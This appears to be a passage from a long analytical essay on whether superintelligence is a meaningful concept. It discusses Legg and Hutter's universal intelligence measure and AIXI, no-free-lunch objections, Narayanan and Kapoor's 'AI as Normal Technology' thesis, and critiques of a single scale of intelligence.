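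AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, using the chosen weights, but another agent can do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player will be saying yes every time. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, the sensible player will die, while a dim player who happens to say no will survive. Legg and Hutter still count the sensible player as more intelligent, because they judge a choice by how well it could be expected to turn out given what the player knew.

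Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues call AIXI the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Because the universal intelligence score gives every agent a number, they can place human-level AI, ASI and AIXI on a single line, and they treat increasingly powerful ASIs as approaching AIXI from below. This lets them discuss the path from AGI to ASI without fixing exact thresholds. They say they do not use the score literally, and that real systems may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others even if the underlying scale is smooth.

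AIXI is a method of learning, so its proper counterpart today is a language model's design and training procedure. A fair comparison with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first.

### Nobody can compute the score

No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces something, one must know whether any shorter program will also produce it. Some programs run forever, and no method can always identify them. So nobody can calculate exact universal intelligence scores in general, and no computer can run AIXI.

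Legg and Hutter reply that their definition doesn't have to be a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so in practice mathematicians check for many. Defining randomness by a fixed list of tests would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

AIXI is uncomputable, but computable agents can come as close as one likes to its maximum score. Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), using a version of the score in which distant rewards count for less and less. For example, a table listing AIXI's reply to every possible history of its first million steps would earn nearly the same reward. Such a table exists as a mathematical object, though it would be absurdly large and nobody has a general way to fill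 it in. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent working from a giant table would be intelligent by their definition, since they judge agents only by results.

Practical tests have to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable, such as a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test takes this approach to letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". Legg and Hutter report that it gave reasonable results with people, but it tests only pattern recognition and gives the person no environment to act in. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the full measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer to the true score without ever reaching it. They say this makes a practical test hard to build.

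### The weights depend on the machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter therefore define complexity relative to a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two.

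A constant difference in program length becomes a constant factor in the weights. With a 100-bit translator, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Even a one-bit difference can change the ranking of agents. If another machine needed 3 bits for Left and 2 for Right, "always right" would score 0.25 and "always left" 0.125, the reverse of the table. The old best learner would score 0.273, and a new one that pressed right first would score 0.336. Legg and Hutter conceded that the choice of machine can affect the order of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

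Leike and Hutter showed how much a bad choice of prior can harm AIXI. They took an arbitrary rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing left, and built a prior that gives high probability to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward after the agent first breaks it. While AIXI follows the rule, this world produces the same evidence as the normal ones, so it never becomes less likely. AIXI breaks the rule only if the reward it expects from following it is already close to zero. With such a prior, AIXI could get only a third of its guesses right when predicting zeros and ones, which is worse than tossing a coin.

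AIXI with one prior can therefore score almost the lowest possible mark on a scale that uses another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum under some choice of machine. The problem remains when AIXI is limited to programs that an actual computer could run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a bad prior that stops AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

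Solomonoff induction is less affected by this problem. A bad prior causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because a predictor observes what happens next whether or not its prediction was right. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior wrongly predicts that an action will turn out badly, it may never take that action and so never discover the error.

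Dominance compares agents task by task and so needs no weights, but it does not solve the ranking problem here. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the weaker one well where they diverge and gives the stronger one nothing. A machine can therefore outperform people on every task only if the set of tasks is restricted. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" imposes such a restriction, so it is an essential part of his definition.

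Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these priors come from unnatural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a short translator between any candidate and an ordinary machine. But if "close to zero" means one part in a thousand, their punishing machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The requirement also assumes that people already agree on which machine is ordinary.

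Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This improves long-run learning, but exploring regardless of the prior can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that one agent that explores this way would take actions it knew were very likely to be disastrous. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a standard for AI.

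### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains an AIXI agent. If two AIXI agents played rock-paper-scissors, neither agent's hypotheses would include the true description of its opponent. AIXI also cannot treat itself as part of the world, because its mathematics separates the agent from the environment. A real computer is part of its environment and depends on it for electricity.

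In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Genewein and colleagues say they address both difficulties by extending the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with other universal agents. The objection mainly applies to the claim that AIXI is the ideal agent for a world that contains others like it. It matters less for the score, which can rank any agent on computable environments whether or not AIXI is among the agents ranked.

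### Whether these are the right tasks

The formula gives the most weight to environments with short programs, which may not be the ones that matter to people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Someone might reject it because the number puzzle is good evidence that people prefer simple patterns, but doesn't show that the situations in which people need help are mostly simple.

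Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to bring the score closer to human concerns. One is to count only tasks of current or future human interest, which would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The other is to keep every computable task but choose a reference machine that gives more weight to the interesting ones. They add that a specialised system, such as a large language model, may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI must eventually outperform it as the tests become broader, if both have had the same training data. So the formula is a better guide to the limit of general ability than to the best system for a given job.

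### No free lunch

Another objection is that a general learner is impossible. David Wolpert published the first "no free lunch" theorems for machine learning in the 1990s, and in 1997 he and William Macready proved similar ones for search, which means finding the best option among many. The theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average.

Suppose a learner has seen the answers to three yes-or-no questions, all "yes", and must predict the fourth. For every possible world in which the fourth answer is "yes", there is another that is identical except that the answer is "no". If all these worlds are equally likely, predicting "yes" is right half the time, and so is predicting "no" or tossing a coin. In general, according to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), every method makes any given level of error in equally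 many possible situations.

Critics have used the no free lunch theorems against universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply to their score because it does not treat all environments as equally likely. Similarly, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of the theorem, then proposes a more reasonable prior based on Kolmogorov complexity.

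This is correct as mathematics, but it doesn't show that the world matches the new prior. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he never claimed that all problems are equally likely. He argues that a method does well only to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on, and that showing the real mix of problems is uneven doesn't show which method fits it. He says that attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, simply assume a particular prior.

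Researchers usually choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they hide part of the data and pick the method that predicts it best. Wolpert showed that picking the method that predicts it worst would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. Nobody would choose the worst predictor, so everyone already relies on some assumption about what the world is like.

Experiments can help show whether such an assumption is true. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from the fact that almost all possible data is patternless. At most one string in 512 of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so if real problems were a random draw from all possible problems, their data would be almost impossible to compress. They trained neural networks on ordinary datasets and used them to compress the correct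 answers, counting the size of the network itself. Most of the answers shrank well below the size they would have had at random, which ruled out a random draw with very high confidence.

They also found that one kind of learner can work in very different fields. Networks designed for images learned to predict the answers from tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks that had been arranged like pictures. Language models, including GPT-3 and even untrained ones, preferred simple sequences to complicated ones. So the real problems in the study and the networks people use to solve them share a bias towards simplicity.

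This evidence greatly weakens the no-free-lunch objection. The worlds in which a good general learner must fail mostly have no patterns, so no human expert could succeed in them either. People tend to collect data where they expect a pattern, so these datasets are a better sample of the problems people would want a machine to solve than of everything that happens. The experiments show that one learner can be good at many things, but not that it can greatly exceed the best people at all of them.

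### What the formula leaves open

Once someone has chosen the weights, the formula ranks every possible agent and sets a maximum. The statement "no machine could be more intelligent than this" is therefore meaningful relative to those weights. Someone who rejects them can choose others and get another ranking, with its own maximum.

The formula alone does not establish where people would rank. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and added that it is "difficult to know without experimental results". A person who knew the weights of the three games could work out the best learner's strategy with a pencil and match its score exactly, so a superintelligence could not do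 better in those games. But the full set of environments includes many in which she would fail. For example, a short program is enough to define a game that rewards recalling a million digits in order. Nobody has measured how much such environments would add to AIXI's lead.

The formula also doesn't show how much intelligence a given amount of computing power would produce, because Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. An agent scores higher if it learns quickly from little experience, but its score doesn't depend on whether it runs on a phone or on every computer in the world.

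Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms are guaranteed to approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but in the simplest of these, steady gains in intelligence require very rapid growth in computing. They think that better ways of searching matter more than brute force in almost every practical field, including chess. They also see a resemblance between AIXI and today's methods, which train a large model to predict text and then add planning, but they consider the arguments for extending those methods to artificial superintelligence neither complete nor conclusive. Physics and the difficulty of some computations set further limits. The theory is therefore compatible with machines that level off slightly above the best people and with machines that go far beyond them.

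## The normal-technology case that the word has no clear referent

Legg and Hutter's formula does not specify where people would rank. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have no fixed rank, because what they can do depends on their tools, which keep improving and now include AI. They therefore reject the usual idea of superintelligence, in which a machine surpasses a fixed human level.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* sets out its case in Part II. By its own description, the essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition. It leaves out replies to most counterarguments, so a reader has to assemble the steps of the argument.

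### The steps of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's target is a popular chart that ranks species along a line of intelligence and shows AI passing people by a vast distance. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed much the same idea in 2026 when he warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Their argument against this picture runs roughly as follows:

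1. The word "intelligence" mixes up capability and power. Power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects on the world.
2. Human power has grown enormously while human biology has barely changed. The growth came from knowledge, tools and technology.
3. AI is another such technology, so better AI also makes people more capable.
4. The right comparison is therefore between AI and people who use AI. A chart with a rising line for AI and a flat line for people misleads.
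5. On most real-world cognitive tasks, human limits are not severe enough for AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess.
6. So there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that writers who warn about superintelligence slide from capability to power, and that the word "intelligence" hides the slide.

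The argument depends mostly on the claim about tools. An astronomer today can predict a solar eclipse to the second, and a person with much the same brain 20,000 years ago could not. The difference comes from telescopes, mathematics and centuries of records. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is that modern people can alter the climate and their ancestors could not. They write that in a sense modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

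But both groups have nearly the same brains, so comparing them shows how much tools add to one kind of mind, not what a different kind of mind would add. Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees is about different minds, and a chimpanzee could not learn algebra even with a library. The essay's section on this point is headed "Human ability is not constrained by biology", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that biology does not fix human ability at one level.

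Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the related objection that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that he had ignored their premise. They held that people became good at forecasting through training and better polling, and may improve further with AI, not that a time traveller from the savannah could predict an election. They added that forecasting needs little computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can already extract almost everything the data contain. If so, a better brain would improve forecasts very little. But this claim is only about forecasting, and the history of human tools does not establish it.

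Comparing AI with people who use AI cannot by itself show that AI will stay within reach of people. Suppose a person working alone scores 50 on some task while AI improves from 40 to 80 and then to 200. On the popular chart, the AI finishes with four times the person's score. But a person who can consult the AI and hand in its answer also scores 200, so the gap disappears. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in the AI counts for the human too. The person would still match the AI if it scored 2 million.

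Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on their claim about tasks, and they give two reasons for it. The first is that people's most obvious weakness, speed, matters in few jobs. In chess it matters so much that a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Where real work demands superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

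The other reason is *irreducible error*, the error that would remain for a perfect reasoner with the same information. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to this limit in many areas, including forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Here they compare AI with trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, rather than with people who use the same AI. This makes the claim testable, because an AI could beat such teams.

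In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share their title with the essay, Narayanan sorts human limits into three kinds: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. The slides do not explain the reasoning, but it is easy to supply for medicine. Nobody can work out all the side effects of a new drug by thinking, so a faster thinker still has to wait for the trial. He concludes, "Our thesis: most tasks aren't like chess."

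### "Incoherent or impossible"

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They put this in parentheses, as one of a few basic premises that come before their arguments about the economy and safety. They did not say which definitions are incoherent and which are impossible, but their arguments suggest the following match.

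| What "superintelligence" means | Likely verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A position far above people on one scale of intelligence | Incoherent | Whether there is such a scale |
| Capability far above that of people with their tools | Impossible on most tasks | How many tasks are like chess |
| Power to reshape the world whatever people do | Impossible through better design alone | Whether limits outside the system hold |

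The charge of incoherence is strongest against definitions of superintelligence that put intelligence on a single scale. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". A defender of the concept can drop the scale, as Chalmers did, and define superintelligence by capability or power, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that she then faces a dilemma.

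Anyone who defines superintelligence by capability has to say whose capability the machine exceeds. Beating people without tools is not very interesting, since people use tools to run hospitals and armies. If the comparison is with people using tools, including AI, the standard rises as the technology improves, and on most tasks there is little room to exceed it.

If she chooses power, the machine needs money, permission, equipment, outside information and other people's cooperation as well as a good design. Narayanan and Kapoor write that much of what holds such a machine in check is, "and should be", outside it. That is why they give little space to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, although Alexander thought it central. Rewriting its own code does not give an AI the results of a clinical trial or a licence to practise medicine.

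The words "and should be" weaken the claim of impossibility. A bank clerk, however clever, cannot send ten million dollars abroad alone if the bank requires two signatures, but this limit lasts only as long as the bank enforces the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", and say that human and political choices could make radically different futures possible, "including AI 2027". A future that people could bring about by choosing badly is possible, even if unlikely. Whether a capable enough system could get round the rules by itself is a separate dispute about power.

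Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion about safety depends more on the dilemma than their main conclusion about the economy does. They expect slow economic change because firms and institutions take decades to absorb a technology, and they say this holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily. That argument could still hold, at least for a while, after a laboratory built a superintelligence. On safety, they argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI is much more tractable to control *if* it will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. Someone who rejects that condition loses this reason for optimism, though the essay offers others, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

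### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after that. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

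The LessWrong critic doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities can increase indefinitely, because they also predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting. The two claims are compatible. AI can keep learning new tasks without limit while its error on any one task approaches a floor. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the floor can move. Better polls, for example, would reduce the error of both human and machine forecasters.

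Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people felt let down. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor called this reaction strange. They expect impacts to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the framework.

They also resist a middle position between their essay and *AI 2027*. They describe the two as worldviews, each with its own mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and warn that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Asked by the *AI 2027* team what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. They concede that if they are wrong,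 they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call both *AI 2027* and their own essay "coherent worldviews", even though *AI 2027* is a story about superintelligence. If the word were incoherent in the way that "the largest whole number" is, a scenario built around it could not be coherent. They may mean only that the scenario's account of cause and effect is consistent. But that account includes machines that far outperform people, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to understand it well enough to disagree with it.

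### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint text. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

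The two sides agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, act autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do almost everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, and the parts of a process that AI cannot do will hold back the rest. The *AI 2027* writers add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

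They also agree that, conversely, if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at shifting to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no obvious jobs to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view has failed or is no longer useful.

When they wrote, neither side expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033. All five thought it possible that a single AI system would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, by 2027 or 2028. None would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagreed about how much can be inferred from high benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform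 the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, while the others treat high scores on some of the same benchmarks as important evidence that AI research is close to automation.

This narrows the dispute about superintelligence. The two camps can agree about every AI system now in use and still disagree about how anyone would get to strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will automate AI research and that progress will then accelerate sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models, because the system would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. They think their framework might still help if progress is slow enough, though they consider strong AGI reached that way too far off to plan for. The joint text also says that the two sides disagree about "the upper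 bound of capabilities", but not where either side puts it.

Narayanan and Kapoor qualify the shared definition by treating any kind of AGI as a *joint property* of a system and its environment. For example, the same program might handle every task of a travel agent in a country where all airlines sell tickets online, and fail in one where some sell them only by telephone. If they are right, no test inside a company could establish that it had built strong AGI, because the test would leave out the environment, which is part of what the term describes.

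AGI is commonly defined as a system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automating a task makes it cheap and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, so the list of valuable tasks changes. They infer that the threshold for AGI will keep moving. The same is true of any definition of superintelligence that compares machines with people of the time.

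### The word in their writing of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not published an essay on the word itself since then, judging by the titles of their main essays. *At a glance* lists these up to August 2026, including one on why AGI is not a milestone and one on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to publish a book on the framework in 2027. For now, the only sources for their recent position are passing remarks.

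Narayanan qualified the thesis most clearly in his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which he published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. The guide is less conditional and says that the thesis holds "even in the face of" self-improvement. However, a footnote to the guide had already conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

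He ended the talk with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". The phrase fits the argument about tools because it describes a great ability that people and machines have together. It also treats superintelligence as something one could have. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the word means nothing, though a closing phrase in a speech is not a definition.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to distinguish two kinds of external limit on AI. Firms adopt AI slowly because they have to change how they work, and this protects jobs. But an attacker can use AI to cause harm without reorganising a company first, so protection against attackers depends on whether AI helps attack or defence more, and on how much governments invest in defences. Their point concerns misuse by people, but it also matters for the dilemma, because the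 slow habits of institutions limit only what AI can do through institutions, and someone has to build the other barriers.

### Whether "incoherent" is too strong

One version of superintelligence is self-contradictory, because no AI can be far more capable than people who have that same AI, have time to use it and are allowed to copy its answers. The definitions from Good, Bostrom and the AI Futures Project avoid this problem because they don't require that people have the AI too.

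Narayanan and Kapoor show that these definitions are unfinished, because none of them fully settles the *human baseline*, meaning the people, tools, team size and time the machine is compared with. That is a good reason to ask for the baseline whenever someone uses the word "superintelligence", but once someone names it, the complaint no longer applies. For example, their own remark that modern people are "superintelligent" beside their ancestors is clear because we know who is being compared with whom.

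The word "superintelligence" can have a clear referent even though ability depends on the environment and the human standard changes. A boat's seaworthiness depends on the sea, but a harbour master can still tell which boats should stay in port. The world record for the mile changes, but "faster than the record" has a clear meaning on any given day.

The concession about recursive self-improvement supports the same conclusion. If the success of a research programme would make Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis likelier to be wrong, the thesis is at least partly a forecast. By contrast, no discovery could make "the largest whole number" refer to something, because the phrase is contradictory. Even an excellent forecast would be an argument that superintelligence is unlikely or far away, which requires the word to mean something.

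The computer scientist Cal Newport makes that kind of argument without attacking the word "superintelligence". Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build machines too capable for people to control, or whether they are possible. If they are possible, he thinks that building them still requires many key technical innovations and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He could not hold these views without a fair idea of what such a machine would be. He is as sceptical as Narayanan and Kapoor about what the AI companies will achieve, and his position needs fewer premises.

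### A definition between the horns

The paper's own account of chess suggests a definition by capability that avoids the dilemma, since it neither uses a trivial human baseline nor leaves the machine almost no room to do better. A person who plays alongside a chess program can hardly improve on it. One could call an AI superintelligent if, on virtually all cognitive tasks, adding a person to the AI no longer improved the result. To exclude a machine that is only slightly better than people, one could also require that experts with every tool except that AI, or another as good, fall far behind it.

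Under this definition, people who use AI are a proper comparison. The test is whether they contribute anything, so the machine does not have to outscore them, which might be impossible. One can check this task by task without a single scale, and the definition does not involve power. Nobody can yet run the test on virtually all tasks, but people could recognise clear cases such as chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that most tasks will never become like chess. They may be right, and superintelligence in this sense would then be impossible in practice. But whether they are right depends entirely on how far it is possible to outperform skilled people in medicine, engineering, politics and other fields, which nobody can learn by examining the word "superintelligence".

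They give another answer in their joint text with *AI 2027*'s writers. They say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, just as machines took over most physical work, and that people would still have plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. These jobs might well survive, but that would not show that people are better at them than AI. A patient can insist on making the final decision about her treatment because it is hers to make, even if a machine would choose better.

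## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence as part of a larger argument. Other critics make this their main objection, arguing that minds differ in too many ways to be ranked, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

### The missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He compared the popular picture of intelligence to the old idea of evolution as a ladder, with simple animals on the low rungs and people near the top. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. No existing measurement would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but it is bad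 at most things people do.

Kelly also argued that no engineer can optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will do each job worse than a specialist. Machines as a class beat people at physical feats such as running and lifting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expected the same of AI.

The animal examples show that some minds have no natural ranking, but other pairs of minds may still have one. The claim about engineering, if true, would make superintelligence impossible, but the concept would still be meaningful. The claim also rests on comparing general systems with the best specialised programs, although a superintelligent system only has to beat people. A general system could predict protein shapes less accurately than AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised program, and still do it far better than any biologist working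 by hand.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they call intelligence "massively multidimensional" and argue that there is no clearly right way to weight the environments when combining performance into one score. If one plausible model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

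Some researchers expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, in combinations that people rarely show. A single blunder by an AI is therefore weak evidence of its overall ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a language model has the other abilities that people with high IQs tend to have.

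Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights applies when a system's results are mixed. If a machine beat people on every task, every reasonable set of weights would put it ahead. They seem to accept this, since they describe a superintelligence as a system with no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans. But they think such a system is much less likely than one with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, because a machine built differently from a brain will probably always be worse at something. This prediction could turn out to be wrong.

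A more radical position rejects comparison altogether. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who think it consists of many capacities tied to particular surroundings. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which direction. This works well on featureless sand but would fail in a forest, where animals do better with landmarks. A realist sees these methods as two solutions to one problem, finding a path. A strict pluralist says the ant and the forest animal face different problems, so it makes no sense to ask which navigates better.

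When larger language models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence and pluralists see a series of separate improvements. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Strict pluralism is also hard to apply to the debate about AI, because people and machines increasingly take on the same problems. For example, a hospital can compare how often a radiologist and a program read scans correctly.

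### Are people general?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the idea that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people are specialists who cannot see their own limits. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to do, such as walking and reading faces. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. It argues that Carlsen is very good for a human but not objectively good at chess, because a program that plays far better is not especially hard to write.

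Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in a December 2025 post on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent agent would do well in every computable environment, as AIXI is meant to. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and made the weaker claim that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

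Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are general in neither sense. Even if a brain could in principle carry out any computation, its lifespan, memory and attention are limited, and it can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Each side is right about the claim it defends. A person with enough time and paper could carry out the best chess program's calculations, but she would still lose to it in an actual game.

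This dispute matters less to superintelligence than it might seem, because Bostrom's definition compares a machine with people in domains of interest and doesn't assume that human intelligence is general. If anything, LeCun's position helps the case for superintelligence. Since people can be bad at chess without knowing it, they may be bad at other things too.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They think no single system will be best at everything, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems and partly because resources are limited. But they accept that engineers could combine specialized systems into a larger one, and a combination that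 exceeded people at every human task would satisfy most definitions of superintelligence.

Measuring intelligence by how fast a system adapts also requires deciding how much each task counts. Suppose one system takes an hour to learn chess and a year to learn surgery, while another takes a week to learn each. Which adapts faster overall depends on how much chess counts compared with surgery.

### Chimpanzees and large machines

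People who warn about superintelligence have mostly conceded that intelligence is not one number. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, which MIRI published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of its leaders, answers "No. But there are levels AI hasn't reached." MIRI accepts that abilities can hit bottlenecks and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. It replies that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between chimpanzees and people, and a similar gap could open between people and machines.

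The chimpanzee comparison shows that one mind can be far ahead of another even without a scale to measure the lead. It doesn't show that any machine will have such a lead over us. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that people don't beat chimpanzees at everything, but argues that the few exceptions stopped mattering once people could irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases. This argument is about power as much as intelligence, so it depends on how closely the two are connected.

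The newsletter also quotes a satirical paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which applies the critics' reasoning to size. The joke is that a machine larger than a human is a confused idea, because "larger" could refer to height, weight or volume, people vary in all of these, and nobody has agreed on a single measure. But a container ship is larger than a person on every measure, so we can call it larger without deciding how to weigh the measures against each other.

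The joke works against the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but less well against Kelly's claim about trade-offs. A shipbuilder can add length and weight together, while an engineer with a fixed budget may have to choose between better mathematics and better conversation. Whether abilities compete in this way is an empirical question, and measurements of current systems provide evidence about it.

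AGI Friday defines AGI as the point at which people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than they are. The exact day might be as hard to identify as the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but that doesn't mean it never comes. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop the argument, disagrees with part of it. He thinks that however skilled AI systems become, they will do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for them. They may learn to avoid tasks where this happens, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that tries to do something big will run into some of those tasks anyway. Easwaran thinks AI would still be dangerous, but that events would look stranger than in stories where the machine solves every problem smoothly.

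### A comparison without a scale

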